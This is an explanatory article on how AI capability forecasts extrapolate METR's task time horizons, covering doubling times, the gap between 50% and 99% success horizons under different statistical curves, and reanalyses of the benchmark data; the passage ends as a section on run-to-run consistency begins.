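# What AI capability forecasts leave out when they extrapolate benchmark scores: reliability, changed conditions and the cost of supervision

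## How a benchmark score becomes a forecast

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of when AI systems will be able to do some kind of work, such as fixing a software bug unaided or carrying out a month-long programming project. Forecasters have tried several starting points, including growth in the computing power used for training, but many of the best-known recent forecasts start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems.

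Raw benchmark scores are hard to use for forecasting. They cannot rise above 100%, AI systems reach that ceiling faster on each new test, and a score of 60% doesn't show what job the system could do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, proposed converting performance on a set of tasks into a length of human working time. METR's chart of task length against release date is now often used in arguments about how fast AI is moving. The New York Times likened it to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of transistor counts on chips, as Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Getting from the test to a predicted date takes several steps, and each step leaves out some of what an employer would care about.

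### From tasks to a time horizon

The procedure starts with a set of tasks, and Kwa and colleagues assembled 170. Sixty-six are one-step questions that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours and cover programming, machine learning, security and general reasoning. The last seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a trading program by writing custom code for graphics chips. Every task comes with written instructions and a scoring program, so it has to be self-contained enough to be scored automatically.

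That requirement already makes the test different from most jobs. Distribution shift is the difference between the mix of tasks and conditions in a test and the mix met in use. The forecast leaves it out from this step on, because every later number describes only this collection of tasks. The choice of tasks can affect the apparent speed of progress as well as its level. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that harder-to-check work may not have sped up in the same way.

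Next, people do the tasks while being timed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. The testers start each task without prior context, so METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer, and a "two-hour task" is one that takes such an outsider two hours. On a handful of real fixes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

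An agent is an AI model given tools and run in a loop so that it can carry out a task of many steps. METR then runs each agent six times on each task, a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and the share of passes is the success rate. All six runs use the same instructions and set-up, so they don't measure robustness, which is how far the success rate holds up when wording, tools or surroundings change. The success rate also leaves out the supervision cost, which is the human time and money spent instructing an agent, checking its output and repairing its failures. Nobody records this cost because a program does the marking, whereas in an office somebody has to find out that a run failed.

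The results now go into a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian write METR's version for a single agent as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here *p(t)* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and the left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α stands for the general strength of the agent, and β for how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The fitting procedure looks for the α and β that best match the observed passes and failures, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of near-identical ones. At a 50% chance the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the curve crosses 50% at

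$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

This is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent has an even predicted chance of success. Take α = 4.8 and β = 0.6, values picked to make the sums easy. The horizon is then 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. On a 64-minute task the same agent has a 77% chance, and on a 17-hour task 23%. (A demand for 80% success would cut this agent's horizon to about a fifth, which is also roughly the ratio that Kwa and colleagues measured.)

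A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long the agent works alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a four-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on each four-hour task. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, METR found that it passed every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

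The single number hides that pattern and most of what people mean by reliability, which covers a high success rate, similar results on every run, and failures that are predictable and limited in harm. Pass-or-fail scoring counts a harmless failure and a wiped database the same. Pooling the runs hides whether their results agreed, and reading the curve at 50% accepts a success rate far below what most employers would. These omissions are easy to miss because "reliability" is used in different senses. METR defines the horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds "with a given level of reliability", meaning only its success rate, while researchers at Princeton use the word for properties that they measure separately from accuracy.

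### From a time horizon to a date

Once every agent has a time horizon, the forecaster plots it against the date on which the model came out. The curve-fitting makes no use of those dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the growth on the plot is an observation and the fit did not put it there. Kwa and colleagues plotted 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on a logarithmic axis and got something close to a straight line, which means exponential growth. The horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. That interval is the doubling time. If *h* is the horizon now, *H* the horizon that some kind of work seems to call for, and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

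$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

A forecast can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and METR later found to have a horizon of 60 minutes. A month of full-time work is 167 hours. Going from 1 hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings, or about 1,450 days at 196 days each (the more exact figure behind "seven months"). So an AI system should have an even chance of completing month-long software tasks in February 2029. Kwa and colleagues, allowing for uncertainty, gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031.

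Forecasters usually adjust the figure they get from extrapolating a trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because the recent doubling time might be shorter than the long-run one.

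How much shorter the recent doubling time is depends on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, but shortened it from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. This was partly because the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and partly because GPT-5's rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend.

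With a doubling time of 131 days, the calculation above gives October 2027 for the month-long task. With 89 days, it gives December 2026. The same starting point, target and organisation's data can therefore produce dates up to 26 months apart, depending only on which period of the trend the forecaster extends. Shorter periods may describe the present better, but they include fewer models.

An error in the level of the horizons matters less. If every horizon is too long or too short by the same factor, the trend line shifts but keeps its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human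 attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about five months at the 131-day pace, and a factor of ten would shift it by about 14 months.

The same arithmetic applies to anything that the benchmark leaves out. If real work is harder than test tasks by a constant factor, the forecast date moves later by a fixed number of months. If the gap widens with each generation of models, or with the length of the task, the slope is wrong and the error grows over time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced a bias of the second kind by giving its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, and asks METR for the data to check.

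### The top of the scale

The trend line has also risen beyond the range that the test can measure reliably. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that to place a model on the chart, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability.

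Cotra puts the estimate for that model at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom. That is about 3.6 doublings, or some 16 months of progress at the 131-day pace. One estimate this uncertain is not enough to show whether the trend has sped up. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Data on how long people take is also sparse for the longest tasks. METR had actual human timings for only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the others.

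In METR's newest results, dated 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues examined public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and concluded that these abilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but work that calls for judgment lags behind coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

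Models are improving even on hard-to-verify tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from such ratings, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will stay difficult to establish. Forecasters who want a trend to extrapolate therefore have to use tasks that a program can score.

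### Whether the scale has equal units

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from the scores of many AI systems on many benchmarks. A statistical model assigns each system a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that the difference between the two best explains the scores. The index can therefore cover far more tests than METR's suite, but its points don't correspond to any quantity outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian describe this trade-off.

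Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the time horizon at 80% success has come with a rise of about five index points. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes this rule of thumb and criticises its use. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that produced the rule, stops giving usable readings at 16 hours, so it cannot be used to confirm his estimate.

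Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's plot whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, raised a more basic objection in August 2026. Claiming that AI is improving steadily, or exponentially, requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The last five points on a benchmark may be far harder to gain than the first fifty. The intervals of the Epoch index come from the shape of the curve its statistical model assumes. If each extra hour of time horizon represented the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about five hours) to Opus 4.6 (about twelve) would exceed all the progress in AI before it. A straight line on a chart may therefore result from the choice of scale and reveal little about AI. Two charts that bend at the same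 moment don't confirm each other either, because people design benchmarks around what current models can almost do.

The time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic axis, on the assumption that each doubling, rather than each added hour, is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing log₂ *t* in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. For most task lengths, the relation between log time and difficulty was close to a straight line. Between 2 and 30 minutes it was almost flat, so a much longer task in this range was hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lee lists GPT-4, from March 2023, at 4 minutes and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 40, so most of that tenfold gain fell within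 the range where difficulty hardly increases.

Lewis's objection seems right about statements like "AI is progressing at a constant rate". It is less of a problem for a forecast that names a horizon and a date, because testers can check whether a model reaches a horizon of 167 hours on a given set of tasks, whatever the units mean. But it does leave somewhat less reason to believe the forecast. The main reason for extending the line is that it has been straight so far. If it is straight partly because of how human time happens to track difficulty on tasks of up to a day, it may not stay straight for tasks of a month.

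### A score, an ability, and work done in use

The last step is to state what kind of work the date applies to, and here forecasts conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is about a score, such as "the best model will reach a 50% time horizon of 167 hours on this suite", and whoever runs the suite can settle it. The second is about ability, that AI will be able to do month-long software tasks in general, including tasks that nobody wrote for a test. The third is about work done in use, that companies will hand such tasks to AI and keep the results.

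Kwa and colleagues predict that, if their results generalise to real-world software work, AI will automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Retellings tend to omit this condition. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and someone who knows a project gets far more done in eight hours than the newcomers whose completion times were used to measure task length.

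Figures from actual use have begun to appear. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often coding agents succeeded on tasks from the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. These figures come from real assignments, so they avoid much of the distribution shift that benchmarks introduce. But at 46%, more than half of the attempts fail, and whether delegating was worth it depends on how long a researcher needs to identify the failures, which a success rate doesn't measure.

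## Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99%

The curve relating an agent's success rate to task length gives its 50% time horizon and also its 80%, 90% and 99% horizons, which are shorter. An employer who needs 99 successes in 100 should look at the 99% horizon, and Thomas Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, thinks that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile. How much shorter the horizon gets depends on the shape of the curve, which METR's data determine fairly well around 50% but much less well near 100%.

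### Three shapes for the success curve

The philosopher Toby Ord took the simplest shape from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that it stays constant throughout a task, as it does for a radioactive atom. If a task is a long series of steps and one failed step ruins the whole, an agent with an even chance of completing a 16-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour one. With *T*₅₀ for the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*T*₅₀. The length at which that chance equals *p* is

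$$T_p = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For *p* = 0.99 the fraction is 0.0145, or 1/69. An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success would have a 14-minute horizon at 99%.

Ord plotted this curve over the success rates of six agents from METR's original data and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. The curve implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

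Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The Weibull has a second number, *k*, which sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. At *k* = 1 the rate is constant, above 1 it rises, as with ageing, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton's estimates for agents cluster around 0.6. Every one of them was significantly below 1, and this is what changed Ord's mind, according to Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. At *k* = 0.6 the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. The horizon becomes

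$$T_p = T_{50} \times \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

The exponent turns 1/69 into about 1/1,160, and the 99% horizon of the 16-hour agent shrinks to 50 seconds.

A falling hazard rate raises the same agent's chance of completing a 32-hour task from 25% to 35%. But if half of all 16-hour attempts still fail, more of those failures come in the first minutes, so the agent does worse on short tasks than a constant rate would suggest.

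METR's own curve is the logistic one from the previous section, which statisticians call log-logistic because it works with the logarithm of task length. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the horizon at any success rate. In the notation used here it is

$$T_p = T_{50} \times \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/b}$$

where *b* is the slope of the curve, this time against the natural logarithm of length. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons of about a fifth of the 50% ones, which corresponds to *b* = 0.86. The 99% horizon is then 1/207 of the 50% horizon.

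These are the horizons of the 16-hour agent under each curve:

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, *b* = 0.86 | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 12 min | 2 h 25 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 15 min | 42 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4.6 min | 50 s |
| 99.9% | 83 s | 19 s | 1 s |

The longest and shortest horizons in the table differ by a factor of about two at 80% and 17 at 99%. The log-logistic fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull, which isn't enough to settle the choice between them. Ord leans towards the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Ord reports a 20-fold gap at 99% between the two curves as Hamilton fitted them, wider than the gap in the table, which uses rounded parameters.

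Ord pointed out in his first paper that a mixture of tasks can produce a falling hazard rate (a *k* below 1) even if the rate is constant within every task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 64 hours on the other half. The longer an attempt has lasted, the more likely it is that the task is one of the easier ones, so the average hazard rate falls. The 50% horizon for the mixture is about 12 hours and the 99% horizon is 6.5 minutes, a ratio of roughly 1/110 instead of the 1/69 for a constant hazard rate. An employer who can tell the two kinds of task apart is better off than the average suggests, because the easier tasks have a 99% horizon of 56 minutes.

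Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on one task ended the same way. About 60% would be expected if chance acted independently in each run. Much of what looks like bad luck during a run therefore seems to depend on which task the agent was given.

### From a shorter horizon to a later date

As long as horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, a forecaster can convert the shrinkage into a delay. The horizon at success rate *p* reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon does, by

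$$\text{delay} = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{T_{50}}{T_p}\right)$$

where *d* is the doubling time. A reasonable value for *d* is 4.3 months. That equals METR's 131 days for models since 2023, and a separate analysis of the same data, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, arrives at the same figure, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. Under constant hazard, going from 50% to 99% takes 6.1 doublings, or 26 months. The log-logistic curve gives 7.7 doublings and 33 months, and the Weibull 10.2 doublings and 44 months. Asking for only 80% costs between 7 and 12 months.

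METR's chart reached about 16 hours in May 2026. Counting from that date, agents that complete 16-hour tasks 99% of the time would arrive between July 2028 and January 2030. The choice of doubling time matters about as much as the choice of curve. The delay is 18 to 30 months at the 89-day doubling time of models since 2024, and 39 to 66 months at the long-run doubling time of 196 days.

Progress may also speed up during the wait. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in autumn 2026 and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If doubling times shortened by the same factor, 26 months would become 14 and 44 would become 23. That assumption is very uncertain because the estimate covers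 one company and uses points on a capability index, which don't convert neatly into time horizons.

The formula also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as it moves towards longer tasks. If *k* or *b* changes from one generation of models to the next, the gap between the 50% and 99% horizons will widen or narrow. Ord reports that *k* has changed little so far, while the overall level of the hazard rate has fallen with each generation. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Because these doubling times are similar, METR expects horizons at success rates above 80% to follow a similar trend.

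In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes commentators' claim that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly everything on it. He replies that the model did so only by the standard of 50% success, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He argues that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the curves at those levels will keep rising. In his view, a chart based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance".

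That last claim goes too far if one of the three curves is roughly right, because a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then imply a 99% horizon of between 1 and 15 minutes. But Marcus is right about the missing data. METR bases its expectation on the trend at 80%, and the way it gets the 80% figure makes that figure weaker evidence than it looks.

### Where the 80% horizon comes from

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon rather than measuring it separately. If every model's curve had the same slope, the two horizons would have to grow at the same rate. METR lets the slope vary between models, so the matching trends show that slopes had not drifted much up to early 2025, but not that anyone had checked the curve at high success rates.

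Thomas Kwa describes how an agent's 80% time horizon can fall even though the agent has improved. If the agent gets better at very long tasks, which it rarely completes, the curve fitted to its success rates becomes flatter and crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

Failures on very easy tasks distort the curve even more. The fitting procedure penalises each failure by the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. The penalty is 0.7 for a failure with a probability of 1 in 2, and 6.9 for one with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Agents occasionally fail at trivial tasks, and the procedure avoids the large penalties by making the whole curve shallower. Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the results were now strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly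 doubled, to over 2 hours.

In METR's actual fit, Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. With that slope, the log-logistic formula gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, or 1/2,300 of the 50% horizon, and a delay of 48 months. Changing the slope of the log-logistic curve can therefore matter more than switching to the Weibull.

It could also mean that the 50% and 80% horizons are now growing at different rates. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released a year later, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times. This is weak evidence, because it comes from two models tested on different versions of the task suite, and Barry's experiment suggests that much of the flattening comes from the fitting. Ord noticed the same mismatch in Claude Opus 4.5 and expected Hamilton's estimate of *k* to explain it, but the estimate was similar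 to those for other agents, and Ord admits to being puzzled.

### Reanalyses of METR's data

Barry's note began with a mistake in METR's software. Until March 2026, the software penalized steep slopes, which made recent models' curves too shallow and raised their 50% horizons. Removing the penalty lowered some of those horizons by up to 20%. Barry then tried about ten other ways to draw the curve, including Hamilton's Weibull and several that assume no formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Almost all the results stayed within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide.

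To compare the alternatives, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the missing results. A logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best, though the Weibull and most of the other logistic variants did nearly as well. This gives some support to the assumption behind the delay formula, but a shared slope might predict best only because individual slopes are hard to estimate.

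The 99% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the model. One variant multiplies every predicted chance of success by 0.995, so that an agent fails at least 1 attempt in 200 even on trivial tasks. Barry took the idea from research that estimates human failure rates on trivial tasks at 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. With *b* = 0.86, the adjustment shortens the 80% horizon by only 3% but more than halves the 99% horizon, from 1/207 to about 1/460 of the 50% horizon. There is no longer a 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough for the agent to succeed that often.

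Noise in the human completion times affects the two ends of the curve in opposite directions. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the lengths METR had to estimate without a successful human attempt fall within a factor of four. If some "one-hour" tasks really take four hours, an agent's failures on them look like failures on short tasks, and the curve flattens. Barry tried to undo this by adding more noise in simulation, recording the effect, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Opus 4.6 that lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 76 minutes. Put into the log-logistic formula, the corrected figures give a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds instead of 19. A correction that takes a third off the headline number nearly quadruples the number that a cautious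 employer would want. (Barry stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain and can't rule out zero.)

ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons 2.3-fold, but it would move the 50% and 99% horizons by the same factor, so the delay would not change.

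The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian matters more for high success rates, because it found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. Their flexible curves predicted held-out results better than a shared-slope logistic on all twelve measures they used. Most of the gain came from older AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the curves nearly coincide, so the 50% horizons that current forecasts start from barely change.

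In the flat stretch, difficulty hardly changes with task length, so an agent's success rate hardly changes either, and a slightly higher required success rate can cut the horizon from 30 minutes to 2 minutes. A 50% horizon of many hours doesn't show this. In the table above, the 99% horizons from the constant-hazard and log-logistic curves, 14 minutes and 4.6 minutes, both fall in the flat stretch. In this range, a task's length is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it, and an employer would learn more from the agent's record on that particular kind of task.

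Moss reached the most pessimistic numbers. He gives every task its own difficulty, as exam designers do with questions, and calculates the 80% horizon both for tasks of average difficulty for their length and for tasks of a given length chosen at random. The random choice is closer to what an employer faces, and the hardest tasks lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The random-task horizon is about ten times shorter than the one for typical tasks. With steady exponential growth, Moss's central date for month-long tasks is September 2028 at 50% success, February 2029 at 80% on a typical task, and October 2030 at 80% on a random one. If growth is faster than exponential, which Moss finds fits the data equally well, the 25-month gap between the first and last dates shrinks to 14 or 17 months.

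METR staff disputed this in the comments. Moss had said that METR's method describes a typical task. The staff replied that it comes closer to describing a random one, because the fit includes every task of a given length, including hard ones, and Moss withdrew the claim. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's two methods gave 80% horizons of about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry, using a model similar to Moss's, had got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ because Moss's model counts errors in METR's estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. If so, 5 minutes is too low. But careful people working from nearly the same data still disagree by a factor of ten or more about an 80% horizon, and horizons at success rates near 99% are even harder to estimate.

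### What measuring a 99% horizon would take

The obvious remedy is to give agents many short tasks and count the failures. Thomas Kwa estimates this would take about 300 highly varied tasks for every band of task lengths. The number has to be this large because an agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 21% chance of passing 30 different tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on 30 tasks is weak evidence of a higher rate. With 300 tasks, an agent with a true rate of 99% would get a perfect score only 5% of the time, so a perfect score is decent evidence that the rate is above 99%. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours. Covering that range in bands that each span a factor of four would take roughly 2,500 tasks.

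The tasks have to differ from one another, because repeating one task or using a narrow set could miss the kind of task that the agent fails in actual use.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them are broken or have a faulty scoring program, a flawless agent scores 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. Kwa therefore wants far fewer than 1% of tasks to have such errors. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long humans take.

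Measuring a 99% horizon is expensive but feasible for tasks of a few minutes. For tasks of a day or more, it looks out of reach for now. Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. METR added far longer tasks in November 2026, but the measurement would require hundreds in each range of task lengths.

### Errors per step

The same mathematics that makes 99% look distant also supports an optimistic argument. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider an agent that gets each step of a task right with probability *q*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It completes *n* steps with probability *q* to the power *n*, so the number of steps it can complete with success rate *p* is

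$$H_p = \frac{\ln p}{\ln q}$$

Ord's constant hazard rate can also be counted in steps instead of minutes. At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times as long.

Each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain in per-step accuracy than the last. Extending it from one step to two takes a rise from 50% to 71%, but from 64 steps to 128 the rise is only from 98.9% to 99.5%. Someone who watched only per-step accuracy would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

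An agent with a 64-step horizon at 50% needs 99.98% accuracy per step to complete the same 64 steps 99% of the time. That is only about one percentage point above its current accuracy, but it means reducing errors by the same factor of 69 as before. Whether this is a small improvement depends on how fast error rates fall. If they halve every 4.3 months, the improvement takes 26 months, as already calculated.

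Sinha and colleagues also tested whether real models follow the formula. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, was giving the correct total less than half the time.

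Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, so the hazard rate was rising. Part of the reason was the length of the conversation. Errors in the record of a model's earlier answers also contributed. The more errors the researchers planted there, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too.

In a test that asked for many steps in one turn, models that reason before they answer completed far more steps than a model that doesn't. DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four, while R1, the reasoning model based on it, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5's figure is the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and its error rate per step is constant, it would succeed 99% of the time at about 30 steps.

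A rising hazard rate in this experiment is compatible with a falling one in METR's data. The running total is a single task with steps of equal difficulty, and the models with rising error rates were ones that don't reason first. METR's curve compares hundreds of different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling rate even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's tasks also allow an agent to run its code, notice an error and fix it, which the formula rules out. If an agent fixed nine in ten of its errors in time, its effective error rate would fall to a tenth and all its horizons would become ten times as long, even though it made errors just as often.

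### Comparing agents with people

People fail at METR's tasks too, so it is unclear whether 99% is a fair requirement. In the original data, the human testers had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. Ord calculated that a constant hazard rate would have left them with 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Hamilton estimates *k* at 0.37 for humans, well below the 0.6 for agents. A Weibull curve gives a 12-hour success rate of 22% with the human value and 9% with the agent value. So if a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on longer tasks. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though a mixture of strong and weak testers would produce the same pattern.

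The Weibull curve also underestimates how often humans succeed at very short tasks. With *k* = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the formula gives people a 99% horizon of about a twentieth of a second. It predicts 95% success on a five-second task, but in the research that Barry mentions, people succeed at least 99% of the time on trivial tasks. The curve may underestimate agents on very short tasks too, in which case the 50 seconds in the table is too short and the 44 months is too long.

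Some analysts drop the fixed success rate and look for the longest task on which an agent still does better than METR's human testers. GPT-5 outperforms them on tasks of up to about four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the same period. At that pace, agents would close the gap with people very soon.

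The trouble with this measure is its arithmetic. In the notation of the previous section, with *h* marking the values for humans, the agent's curve and the human curve cross at

$$\log_2 t = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_h}{\beta - \beta_h}$$

As the agent's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the result becomes extremely large. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-paid or better-motivated testers had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the result would be 36 minutes.

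METR has never relied much on its testers' success rates. It hired them to find out how long tasks take, and according to Thomas Kwa they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The testers' success curve suggests that people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, which is hard to believe for employees who have a month to do the work and can ask a manager for help. The comparison shows that a fixed 99% requirement can be stricter than any success rate employers get from people, but it can't be used to set a better requirement until somebody measures how often people succeed under normal working conditions.

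## Uneven results across repeated runs and reworded instructions

Two different agents can both have a success rate of 60%. Agent A always solves the same 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and never solves the other 40. Agent B solves each of the 100 tasks six times out of ten. If testers run every task once, both agents score about 60%. An employer who works out which tasks agent A can do could assign it those and keep the other 40 for staff. This wouldn't work with agent B, which could fail at any task.

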